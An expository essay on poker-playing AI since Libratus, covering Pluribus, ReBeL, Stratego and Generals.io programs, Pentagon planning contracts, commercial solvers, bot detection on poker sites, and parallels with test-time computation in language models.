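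Poker players reacted with more hostility than Sandholm had expected. After the Claudico match, he said, he "probably became the most hated person in the world of poker" and received "everything just short of death threats". Online players bet money against opponents they can't see, so a strong program could threaten their income as well as their pride. When the Science paper came out, a commenter on Slashdot's *CMU Researchers Reveal How Their AI Beat the World's Top Poker Players* (2017) predicted that high-stakes online games would soon end and only the smallest would stay largely human. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, added "poker pro" to a list of threatened jobs that already included taxi drivers and radiographers. Sandholm replied on the podcast that people still enjoy chess, and that top players were already borrowing from the program's "very Martian ways of playing poker".

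AlphaGo had made many people assume that any new success in AI must come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Libratus had no neural network. Wired reported this at the time and said the program relied mainly on reinforcement learning, or extreme trial and error (quoted in Lowflops, *Libratus poker AI beats several of the world's best players*, 2017). Several other outlets also used the term "reinforcement learning", but Sandholm told a podcast that Libratus "did not use learning methods".

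Both descriptions are defensible. Libratus improved by playing against itself, as a reinforcement learner does. But a typical reinforcement learner sees only the result of the action it took, whereas the traverser in Monte Carlo CFR also goes back and tries the other actions, which it can do because it has the complete rules. Nautilus wrongly treated reinforcement learning as an alternative to machine learning, when it is a branch of it.

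Sandholm told Eadicicco that Libratus needed new algorithms in all three of its parts, and that improving only two would not have been enough. The published tests support this only for subgame solving.

Libratus didn't use deep learning, which mattered because its win showed that the methods behind AlphaGo weren't the only route to superhuman play. Sandholm said that game-theoretic methods also have the advantage of provable guarantees, while with deep learning "you kind of cross your fingers". This overstates the difference for Libratus, because no theorem covered the program as it played, and its developers, like those of deep learning systems, had to run it against strong opponents to find out how good it was. Sandholm conceded that equilibrium strategies are as hard for people to understand as neural networks.

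DeepStack used neural networks and beat professionals in the same winter, so the result is not evidence against deep learning in games of this kind. Sandholm's own group also used neural networks in work it was presenting at the December 2018 conference where he gave his podcast interview.

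## Which limits fell between 2018 and 2026

Libratus needed a supercomputer, played one opponent at a time, and relied on card groups and bet sizes that people had designed. It also played a game in which an opponent can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards and one side wins whatever the other loses. Researchers have since overcome most of these limits, though a single program has rarely overcome more than one or two.

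### Playing from a laptop

Libratus relied on a huge precomputed blueprint strategy early in the hand because solving the rest of the hand during play took too long. DeepStack searched only to a limited depth, but preparing its neural networks took over a million core hours. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* introduced a method that needed far less computation.

To show why ordinary depth-limited search fails, the paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose Anna chooses first and keeps her choice hidden. If she looks one move ahead and assumes that Ben will play his equilibrium strategy, all three options are worth zero to her. She then has no reason to avoid playing rock every time, but if she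 does, Ben could win by switching to paper.

The remedy is to let Ben choose how he will play from the point where the search stops. Suppose he can choose between always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors. If Anna plays the three with probabilities r, p and s, she averages

- p − 2s if he chooses rock
- 2s − r if he chooses paper
- 2r − 2p if he chooses scissors.

Anna avoids losing only if none of these is negative, which requires r = p = 2s, so r and p are 40% and s is 20%. The search now finds this mixture, although it still looks only one move ahead.

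Ben's options have to include the replies that matter. If they included only rock and paper, Anna would play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, expecting to win 0.4 points a game. With that strategy, she would lose 1.6 points a game if he always played scissors.

In poker, each option is a complete strategy for the rest of the hand. The opponent must pick the same option in situations they can't tell apart, but can pick differently everywhere else. Ten options at each of 100 decision points therefore allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is probably why a few options are enough in practice. The paper's program, Modicum, gave its opponent ten options at the end of the pre-flop and four at the end of the flop. The four were the blueprint and three distorted versions of it: one that folded far more often, one that called more and one that raised more.

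Modicum's blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with 3 million for Libratus. Modicum played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and took about 20 seconds a hand. The table shows its winnings in mbb/hand, with 95% margins of error, against two earlier champions that took 2 million and 250,000 core hours to prepare.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
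|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one option for the opponent | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several options | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Most of Modicum's gain against Baby Tartanian8 came from using search at all, but the extra options turned a small loss into a small win. Modicum also responded to the exact size of an opponent's bet from the first betting round, which Libratus could do only from the third round, the turn.

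In a test on a small two-round game, the program had to answer a bet of three quarters of the pot that was missing from its abstraction. With only one option for the opponent, the program did worse than if it had rounded the bet. With 16, it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

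Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/hand, so Modicum was probably the weaker program, as its developers acknowledged. Modicum never played professionals, but it showed that beating the best program of 2016 did not require a supercomputer.

### Six players

Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 that every superhuman result in strategic reasoning so far had involved only two sides. He and Brown, who was by then at Facebook, had just built Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em.

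An equilibrium strategy offers much less protection in a game with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any arrangement with gaps of 120 degrees is an equilibrium. Suppose Anna takes 0 degrees, planning for an equilibrium at 0, 120 and 240. Ben takes 60, planning for 60, 180 and 300, and Carol takes 130, planning for 10, 130 and 250. Each has played part of an equilibrium, but Ben is squeezed between two neighbours while 230 degrees of the ring lie empty. In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies taken from different equilibria always form an equilibrium together.

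Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with more than two players, and CFR is not guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat good players instead of one that played an equilibrium.

Pluribus kept the structure of Libratus, a blueprint plus search during play, and added an improved form of the search in Modicum. Modicum let only the opponent choose how to continue past the depth limit, which made the program too cautious. In Pluribus, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus itself, could choose among four strategies. Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the depth of the search cut the computing and memory needed by at least a factor of 100,000.

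Pluribus used unsafe solving throughout, so its calculations treated opponents as having played earlier betting rounds by its own strategy. To reduce the risk from this assumption, it always solved again from the start of the current round instead of from its latest decision. This allowed for opponents who had departed from that strategy at any point in the round.

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud rates of the time. Brown put the cost of training Libratus at about $100,000. Libratus thus cost about 700 times as much but used only about 240 times as many core hours, so some of the saving came from cheaper computing (the $144 is based on the discounted rates that cloud companies charge for spare machines). During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus.

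In the main test, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands with Pluribus over 12 days. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. Players received between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on how well they did. Pluribus's win rate, adjusted for luck using AIVAT, was 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.

Pluribus's win rate was high for six-player poker, but the evidence is weaker than it was for Libratus. The result was 1.9 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.7 for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm report a P value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which considers only the possibility that Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

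In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, both winners of major tournaments, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 32 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, luck would have produced results this good across the two experiments about once in 500 attempts.

It's less clear whether Pluribus was better than the best player. After the paper was finished, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the strongest at this form of poker, played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. According to Facebook AI (2019), he lost 5 mbb/hand with a standard error of 10, a result indistinguishable from breaking even. Dong Kim's result had left the same doubt about Libratus.

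Claudico had often limped, against the advice of poker books. Pluribus tried limping early in its training but gradually dropped it, except from the small blind, where calling costs only half as much. Only the small blind can limp in the two-player game, so the books may be right about a full table even if limping was right for Claudico. Pluribus also made donk bets far more often than professionals do, although the books advise against them.

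Brown and Sandholm concluded that their methods could produce superhuman play in some games without strong theoretical guarantees. That seems right, but poker is a fairly favourable example. Most players fold early, so many hands soon have only two players left. The rules also forbid players to team up, and the organisers asked the professionals not to. Facebook AI acknowledged that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that self-play can fail even in very simple games that require coordination.

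### Replacing the hand-made parts

Pluribus still grouped similar hands, and its developers chose its bet sizes manually. A program that learned everything from the rules, as AlphaZero had in chess and Go, would need neither. But AlphaZero learns the value of each position, and in poker a position's value depends on both players' ranges.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) treats the players' beliefs as part of the position, which gives each position a definite value. The paper's approach can be illustrated with a version of poker in which the players can't see their own hands but a referee can. Anna announces that she will bet with every winning hand and half her losing ones, and the referee looks at her hand and acts for her. If winning and losing hands were equally likely beforehand and the referee bets, both players now know that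 the chance of a winner is two thirds. The game is strategically the same as before, but neither player has private information, so it is a perfect-information game. Its positions, which the paper calls public belief states, consist of the public cards and bets plus the probability of every hand.

However, this makes positions and moves very large. If each player holds one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise, a position includes 104 probabilities and a move is a list of 156.

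The program in the paper, ReBeL, learned these values by playing against itself:

1. It started from the beliefs at the beginning of a hand and solved a few actions ahead. A neural network supplied the values at the point where the search stopped.
2. It added the values it had just computed for the starting position to the network's training data.
3. It picked one of the positions at the end of the search and repeated the process from there until the hand was over.

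DeepStack's developers had trained their networks on random situations. The ReBeL paper compares this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. In a test on a smaller form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained by self-play came close to equilibrium.

ReBeL also needed no opt-out payoffs to play safely, which is surprising in light of the modified rock-paper-scissors game. Suppose Ben's solver calculates that Anna plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. His best response to that mixture is to play paper every time, but an Anna who knew this would play scissors every time. ReBeL instead stops its solver at a random iteration and responds as if everyone had played that iteration's strategies. It might play only paper in one game and only rock in another, but over many games its choices average out to the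 equilibrium mixture.

Brown and his co-authors proved that a program playing this way approximates an equilibrium if its network is accurate enough. They also noted that every earlier competitive program that used search had relied at least partly on unsafe solving. Libratus was one of them, so ReBeL's theorem matched its actual play more closely than Libratus's had.

ReBeL's developers still used their knowledge of poker to limit it to nine actions at each decision, although it added an opponent's unexpected bet to its calculation. But they varied the stacks and bet sizes in training, so ReBeL could play with any number of chips, whereas Libratus had prepared only for 20,000.

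ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/hand with a standard error of 5, much better than Modicum's result, and it also beat Dong Kim. But it beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 mbb/hand with a standard error of 4, far less than Libratus's 63. These results give little reason to think ReBeL was stronger than Libratus, though it relied on less human knowledge. It also needed a lot of computing power, using up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its training data.

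In chess or Go, both players can see the whole position, so ReBeL reduces to something like AlphaZero. Its developers tested it only on poker and a dice game. *Student of Games* (2021), published in Science Advances in 2023, went further by applying one algorithm to chess, Go, hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location is usually hidden. The algorithm played all four well, though specialised programs remained stronger at chess and Go. Scotland Yard was a useful addition because it requires planning much further ahead than a hand of poker.

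These methods share a restriction that is not apparent in poker. A public belief state needs a probability for each set of private information a player might have. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 pairs of cards, and the fugitive in Scotland Yard can be in about 200 places. A network can take lists of that length as input, but according to the ReBeL paper, the approach becomes intractable in games where the players have little knowledge in common.

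### Far more to hide

Stratego has too many possible hidden arrangements for any computer to consider each one separately, as Libratus did with poker hands on the turn and river. Each player sets up 40 pieces, including a flag and six bombs, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are until two pieces fight. There are about 1.4 × 10³³ ways to arrange a player's 40 pieces, counting identical pieces as interchangeable. A list with a four-byte probability for each arrangement would fill more than five billion yottabytes.

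For this reason, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ruled out the search methods that had worked in poker. The program it describes, DeepNash, chose each move without search, using a neural network that took the board position as input.

In self-play, strategies can keep circling an equilibrium without settling on it. CFR avoids this by averaging its strategies over time, which is easy in a table but awkward with a neural network. DeepNash uses a penalty instead, according to Physics Today. It starts with a reference strategy and changes the game to penalize players for departing too far from it. It trains until play in the changed game stabilizes, then makes the resulting strategy the new reference and repeats the process.

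DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, according to Google DeepMind (2022). Earlier programs had struggled to get past amateur level. But a high ranking on a website doesn't show that a program can beat the world's best player, which Libratus's developers had tried to do in poker.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford did so with a program called Ataraxos, and they brought search back. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report in Ars Technica, attributes much of its strength to a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are. Ataraxos chooses a move roughly as follows:

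1. The second network looks at how the opponent's pieces have moved. A piece that has moved can't be a bomb or the flag, for instance, and one that retreats from a weak attacker is probably weak itself.
2. The program uses these estimates to generate a number of plausible arrangements.
3. It simulates what would follow from each promising move in those arrangements.
4. It chooses its move on the basis of the results.

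This requires only a sample of what the opponent might have, instead of a calculation for every possibility. The drawback is that the program does not work out a balanced strategy for every arrangement of its own pieces, whereas Libratus did so for every hand. It presumably depends on its first network, which learned through self-play, to keep it from bluffing too often or too rarely.

That network played 163 million games against itself, while DeepNash had needed about 34 times as many. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same work, says that the program made large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller, more careful ones later, to keep it from cycling through the same strategies. Training used 16 graphics processors for a week, and the second network used four more for four days.

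Ataraxos then played 20 games online over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The developers' archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, quotes another former champion, Vincent de Boer, who thought the format put the program at a large disadvantage. Ataraxos never changed its strategy, so Niemeijer could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next.

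The Stratego match lasted only twenty games, compared with 120,000 hands of poker for Libratus, but Stratego has no deal and no dice, so much less depends on luck. If the two sides had been equally likely to win each decisive game, either side would have won by 15 to 1 or better in about one match in 2,000, which is not far from the one in 5,000 for Libratus. The choice of opponent is also less open to question than in Pittsburgh, where only one of the three top-ranked specialists played.

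The result is weaker evidence of how exploitable Ataraxos is. Nobody can calculate that for a game of this size, and three weeks isn't long for one person to find a flaw. Brown and Sandholm pointed out in 2019 that top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II lost to AI programs at first and then learned to beat them. They suggested this happened because the training methods didn't guarantee an equilibrium. The same worry applies to Ataraxos, although its 38 wins in 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship are reassuring.

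*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) describes a program that faced more determined opponents in an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, but this program used no belief states and no solver. Its network played against itself and became more likely to repeat whatever had led to wins. Training took a week on four graphics processors.

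The program finished first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, where anyone could look for its weaknesses. It also beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first score leaves no real doubt that the program was the better player. The second is weaker evidence, because two equal players would produce a score at least that lopsided about 6% of the time.

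Libratus outperformed earlier programs because it solved subgames during play. Straka and colleagues have since shown that a network can beat the best people at a large game with hidden information without solving anything during play. However, their approach gives up any theorem limiting how badly the network could lose.

### When players need each other

All these wins came in games without negotiation, whereas Diplomacy depends on it. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, talk in private before each turn, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to get far, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

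Self-play from the rules alone works badly here. In the car sale described earlier, a program that had only bargained with copies of itself might settle on $17,000 every time, then fail to reach a deal with a dealer used to $19,000. A Diplomacy program needs information about what people expect of an ally, which the rules don't contain.

Cicero, which Brown helped develop and Meta presented in Science in November 2022, therefore learned from records of human games. It predicted each player's likely moves, used those predictions to plan its own, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

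Cicero's result is strong, but it isn't a win over the world's best players like Libratus's. Cicero also needed human examples to learn from, whereas Libratus's developers had been proud that it learned without any. The technique behind Ataraxos has since worked in Hanabi, but the players in that card game all win or lose together, so nobody has a reason to break a promise.

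## What became of the promised uses, and of poker

In December 2017 Sandholm and Brown guessed that their line of research would reach all games with hidden information within 10 to 15 years. The later wins at Stratego and Generals.io suggest this was about right, or even a little cautious. They gave a range of 10 to 50 years for uses outside games, such as negotiation, auctions, finance and military planning. That range starts in December 2027, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong, but as of late 2026 there is little public evidence that anyone relies on Libratus's methods for real decisions.

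### Business, finance and medicine

Strategic Machine, a company that Sandholm founded, holds an exclusive licence to the Libratus technology. According to Spice, the company's purpose was to apply strategic reasoning to "many different applications". Brown and Sandholm disclosed in their paper that both had an ownership interest in it.

An exclusive licence normally shuts other companies out, so the commercial future of Libratus depended largely on Strategic Machine. In December 2020 Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the company was applying the technology to business, finance and gaming. Neither announcement names a customer or gives a result, and no public account seems to describe a product in use. The technology may still have succeeded, since a trading firm with a better strategy would have good reason to keep it secret.

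Even less has come of the proposed medical uses. At the time of the Claudico match, The Robot Report suggested that a similar program might plan a patient's treatment or help design drugs that are less prone to resistance. These were research ideas, and there is no sign that doctors have used a descendant of Libratus for either.

Sandholm does have a well-documented medical success, but it is unrelated to poker. The US national kidney exchange has used an algorithm from his group since 2010, seven years before Libratus played, according to the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*. The algorithm finds the best set of swaps among patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. This is a very hard search problem, but unlike poker, it involves no opponent.

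### The Pentagon contracts

Military planning is the only promised use that is well documented. Sandholm founded a second company, Strategy Robot, in early 2018. That August it received a two-year, $10 million contract with the US Army, according to Card Player. The contract came through the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the American military adopt commercial technology. Mönch writes in *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* that the purpose was to find out how to apply Sandholm's algorithms to military simulations. War game designers usually write only a few strategies for the enemy, and a program that computed its own could make the enemy much less predictable.

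The Air Force Research Laboratory paid Strategy Robot $2,699,987 under a later contract for work between December 2020 and August 2022, through a federal programme that funds research at small companies. HigherGov's procurement database lists the contract as *FA864921C0006* and includes the company's own summary of its proposal.

| Start | Customer | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | US Army, through the Defense Innovation Unit | $10 million | Apply the algorithms to military simulations |
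| November 2018 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Not given | An unnamed class of Air Force planning problems |
| December 2020 | Air Force Research Laboratory | $2.7 million | Extend that work to more general Air Force planning |

The middle row comes only from the company's summary and may describe work under the first contract instead of a separate one. In the summary, the company pitches its work by arguing, plausibly, that the military plans with simulations, tabletop exercises "or worse: gut feel", and barely explores what either side could do.

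HigherGov lists the Air Force contract as complete and fully funded, which means the government paid and the contract period ended. The listing doesn't show whether the software produced better plans than officers did, or whether anyone used its plans. In CBS News' *Can AI be trusted in warfare?*, from 2023, Sandholm refused to comment on the war in Ukraine. Asked whether the principles behind the poker program were being applied to war, he replied, "for military strategy operations and tactics in general, yes." Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2020 that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence. The company and the university both describe the technology as in use, but neither has published a test of it, and secrecy and a lack of results are equally plausible reasons.

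Carnegie Mellon also described these as "opponent exploitation" products, among other things. Libratus was designed not to exploit its opponents' habits, so Strategy Robot's products are probably more than Libratus adapted for military use.

### What the Pentagon was still asking for in 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to propose an engine for planning and war games that sounds much like Libratus. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) summarises the call, which closed on 24 June. The engine must compute approximate Nash equilibria in large, zero-sum, imperfect-information games by playing against itself. Applicants needed a mature prototype and figures for its performance against teams of human experts.

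What appears to be the text of the call, published by G2Xchange, sets several conditions:

- The engine's plans must beat those of expert planners, and its ability to defeat experienced "red teams", who play the enemy, matters most.
- Commanders must be able to understand why it recommends a plan, so a single large neural network won't do.
- It must handle anything from a dogfight to a campaign with thousands of ships, aircraft and ground units.
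- It should run on ordinary workstations.
- It must have a usable answer ready whenever someone stops it, and a better one if they wait.

CFR already meets the last condition, because its average strategy tends to improve the longer it runs. Modicum showed that a workstation can be enough for poker. Making equilibrium strategies understandable is harder, and Sandholm conceded that people find them as opaque as neural networks.

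The call describes current planning as slow and dependent on people, and estimates that planners consider a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible plans. Eight years after Strategy Robot's first contract, then, at least one part of the Pentagon didn't regard the problem as solved. The demand for a mature prototype suggests that it thought some company was close. The listings name no winner. (The buyer was the Strategic Capabilities Office, according to Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* (2023). Govly's date looks like a mistake, because the reference number belongs to the 2026 round.)

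Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had also hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that takes a different approach by combining language models with simulations and war games.

### The simulator problem

Stronger algorithms don't remove the obstacle that Sandholm and Brown named in 2017, which is the difficulty of turning a real situation into a well-defined game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) concludes that large amounts of hidden information are "no longer prohibitive", and that practical AI is within reach wherever people can build "fast, accurate simulators". A poker simulator needs only a deck of cards and the rules, while a war simulator depends on many guesses about missiles, weather, morale and what the other government wants.

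In Anna's game, a wrong guess about the cards can reduce her winnings. Suppose she believes she has the winning hand half the time, so she bluffs with half her losing hands and expects at least 75 chips on average from a pot of 100. In fact she has it only a third of the time. She therefore bluffs as often as she bets a winner, and if Ben always calls she averages 1/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100 = 33 chips. With the right number in her model, she would have bluffed with a quarter of her losing hands and guaranteed herself an average of 50. Her strategy has an exploitability of zero in the game she solved, but not in the game she is playing.

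Poker players can find out whether to trust a program by playing against it. Jason Les told CBS News that he would have rejected the AI's advice at the beginning, and that he gained confidence in it only over thousands of hands. A commander can't fight thousands of wars to test a program, and although thousands of simulated wars could usefully show that it is good at the simulation, both the program and the simulation could rest on the same wrong assumption.

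The call specifies zero-sum games. A dogfight fits that description fairly well, but a whole war fits it badly because both sides may prefer a ceasefire to escalation, just as the car buyer and the dealer both prefer a sale.

### Why the code stayed private

Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play heads-up no-limit hold'em for money. In a note at the end of their *Science* paper, they wrote that "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits." They published pseudocode, which describes the steps of the main algorithms but can't be run as a program, so that other researchers could reproduce the work.

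The same note discloses the exclusive licence. Free code would have undercut that licence, so withholding it also suited the company's owners. The stated reason could still be true. Brown gave a similar reason for Pluribus in 2019, telling Business Insider that his team had withheld the code partly because of its possible effect on the poker community.

Keeping the code private probably stopped casual cheats from running a superhuman bot the next day, but it could not stop a competent team with time and money. A reader commenting on *Let's read superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, a discussion of the Pluribus paper, pointed out that anyone with the pseudocode would only have to write the program again. But that would be harder than it sounds, since Sandholm and Brown said that the poker-specific shortcuts in their code took a while to understand and implement correctly.

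Nor did it keep equilibrium strategies away from poker players, who could already buy software that computed them.

### Solvers

Players call these programs solvers. PioSOLVER, one of the best known, went on sale in 2015, about two years before the Libratus match. A player typically uses one like this:

1. The player enters the public cards, the pot, the stacks and a range for each side, meaning how likely each is to hold every possible hand.
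2. The player chooses which bet sizes to allow.
3. The solver improves both sides' strategies, with CFR or something similar, until neither could gain more than a small fraction of the pot by changing.
4. It then displays how often each hand should check, bet, call, raise or fold, and how much each option is worth.

This is much the same job that Libratus did on the turn, but the player does it at home after the game and can spend hours on it. Online services later made it quicker by solving huge numbers of common situations in advance, so a subscriber only has to look up the answer.

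A solver's answer depends heavily on the first two steps. It takes both ranges as given, as unsafe solving does, so the advice can be poor if an opponent reaches that point with different hands. It also can't recommend a bet size that the player left out. In Anna's original game, the best guaranteed result from a bet of b chips is 50 + 50b/(100 + b). If she lets the solver choose between a third of the pot and the whole pot, it picks the whole pot and she gets 75. If she also allows one and a half times the pot, she gets 80.

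Professionals now bet well below and well above the usual range of half the pot to the whole pot, and solvers let them work out when to do so. A bluff of a third of the pot breaks even if it succeeds a quarter of the time, so a player can bet small with many ordinary hands. An overbet, a bet larger than the pot, needs to succeed much more often. At one and a half times the pot, a bluff must succeed 60% of the time to break even.

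Solvers also made mixed strategies normal. Some players glance at the second hand of a watch or use a random number to decide whether to bluff. Few can follow a solver exactly. Les told CBS News that an AI can play a certain hand 13% of the time, which he thought was too complex for a human mind. Players therefore simplify, for instance by using one bet size where the solver uses three. This often loses them little money, because when a solver mixes two actions with the same hand, they are worth almost the same against an opponent who also plays the solver's strategy. They risk losing more if opponents notice the pattern and adjust.

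These changes probably owe more to solvers than to Libratus. A player could run a hand through a solver, change one card and run it again, as many times as they liked, but nobody outside the team could use Libratus to analyze a particular hand. Libratus did make huge and tiny bets in public in January 2017. Sandholm believed that top players were borrowing from it, and some may well have got the idea of a bigger bet from watching the match. In 2019 Brown predicted that Pluribus was "going to change the way that professional poker is played", but the change was already under way, and Pluribus was never available to study with.

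### Bots and real-time assistance

The same software can help a player cheat, either through a bot that plays by itself or through real-time assistance, in which a person plays but consults a solver or a stored library of solutions during the hand. Large poker sites generally allow players to study with solvers between sessions but forbid using them during play.

Computing power stopped being much of an obstacle years ago. DeepStack ran on one graphics card, and Brown told Business Insider that software like Pluribus could probably run on an iPhone with only a slight loss of playing strength.

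Sandholm and Brown nevertheless doubted that bots would end online poker. They argued that sites only have to catch enough bots to make running one unprofitable, and a site that catches a bot confiscates the bot's entire bankroll. For example, a bot that wins 50 mbb/hand after fees in a game with a $1 big blind earns five cents a hand. If it keeps $2,000 in its account, its owner loses money when the site catches it within 40,000 hands on average. If the bot wins twice as much per hand, the site has to catch it within 20,000 hands.

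A site can't meet that deadline by looking for accounts that win too much. With as much luck per hand as in the Libratus match, a bot winning 50 mbb/hand would have to play about 300,000 hands before its measured edge was two standard errors above zero, and by then it would have won $15,000. Many honest professionals also win at that rate.

The way an account plays reveals more. If a solver bluffs with some type of hand 30% of the time, a bot that copies it will almost always bluff between 27% and 33% of the time over a thousand such decisions. A person might stay that close to the solver's rate in one kind of situation, but could hardly do so in hundreds. Sites can also look at how long a player takes to act, what other software is running, and whether several accounts make the same unusual choices.

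Real-time assistance is harder to catch. A human still produces the timing and mouse movements, the solver can run on a second computer, and someone who cheats only in the largest pots leaves few decisions to examine. A cheat can also make deliberate small mistakes, which lose little money and make the play match the solver's less closely. If a site sets its threshold low enough to catch such people, it will sometimes accuse a player who has studied very hard.

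This makes the sites' own figures hard to interpret. A rise in banned accounts can mean more cheating or better detection, and it leaves out cheats who weren't caught. The amount refunded to victims has the same limitation. Sites would get a better measure by running their own bots, without telling their security teams, and publishing how many hands each bot played before it was detected.

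## The result reread in the time of language models

In a question-and-answer session in December 2017, Noam Brown was over 90% confident that AI would still be unable to write a thought-provoking novel ten years later. He recalled this prediction in a 2026 interview with the researcher Francois Chaubard (The Transcript Desk, *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*) and admitted that it was "not looking great". By then he was working at OpenAI on reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

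Brown now uses Libratus as evidence that computing at the moment of decision can replace a very large increase in training. He made a similar argument before he joined OpenAI, saying in an interview with Imbue (2023) that language model researchers were focusing on bigger models and more training while the computing used for each answer stayed fixed.

### Twenty seconds a hand

The best-known version of the claim comes from Brown's *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a TED talk recorded in October 2024. According to a summary by TwinMind, he said letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. At first he thought the result was a bug. In his first three years as a doctoral student, he had scaled up his programs by a factor of only 100.

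The evidence in his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), is a graph for a "medium-sized poker game" in his 2017 paper with Sandholm on subgame solving. The full game is too large for anyone to calculate a strategy's exploitability, so any figure for it has to be an extrapolation.

In the paper's large two-round game, the best form of subgame solving brought exploitability down to 49.3 mbb/hand with 200 card groups. A blueprint with 150 times as many groups reached 41.4 without any solving during play. So at that level, search reduced exploitability almost as much as a 150-fold increase in card groups.

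Search also improved the larger blueprint, from 41.4 to 9.8. If the trend continued, matching that without search would take about 40 times as many groups as the larger blueprint has, enough to give every distinct hand its own group. Even starting from 200 groups, the number can grow only about 6,400-fold before reaching that limit. A factor of 100,000 therefore can't be a measured ratio of card groups in this game, though it could come from extrapolating results for another game.

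Modicum, the program that ran on a four-core processor, provides a rough check in the full game. Using about 20 seconds of computation per hand, it matched or slightly outperformed Baby Tartanian8, which had taken nearly 3,000 times as many core hours to prepare. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs also used different algorithms, but it supports the general claim, though not the specific number.

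The number of possible boards is also a good reason to expect a large factor. Poker has 1,755 essentially different flops, and 49 cards can follow each on the turn, which makes almost 86,000 combinations before any bets are counted, though some are equivalent. A blueprint has to divide its computation among all of them, whereas a program that starts solving once the turn card is dealt has to solve only one.

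But solving hands during the match took Libratus half as much computing as building its blueprint, and the total rises with every hand played. Brown mentions the same problem for language models in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview. He adds that if a model thinks for three weeks, researchers have to wait three weeks to find out how well it did.

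### What written reasoning lacks

Like Libratus, a reasoning model uses computation to work on the specific problem it is given. But Libratus's search had exact rules, exact payoffs and some theoretical limits on the harm from bad estimates, and a language model's written reasoning doesn't automatically have any of these.

Libratus's solver could list every card that might come and every bet in its subgame, and it always worked from the correct hand. A language model can recite the rules of poker, but nothing forces its reasoning to follow them. It can also misread its own hand, and then more reasoning doesn't help much. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours among the public cards, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

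The solver also knew exactly how many chips each player would win at the end of every line of play. A model reasoning in words has no such score unless something outside it can check its work. Chaubard raised a related objection in his interview with Brown. He argued that a model trained only on examples of bubble sort, a slow way of sorting a list, would never reason its way to merge sort, a much faster method.

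Brown agreed about a model trained on nothing else. But he said that varied training data give a model some chance of finding a better method, and that it is easy to verify that one method sorts faster than another. This is a good answer for sorting, and for much of mathematics and programming. It works less well in poker, where a single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, so it would take thousands of hands to tell that a new strategy was better.

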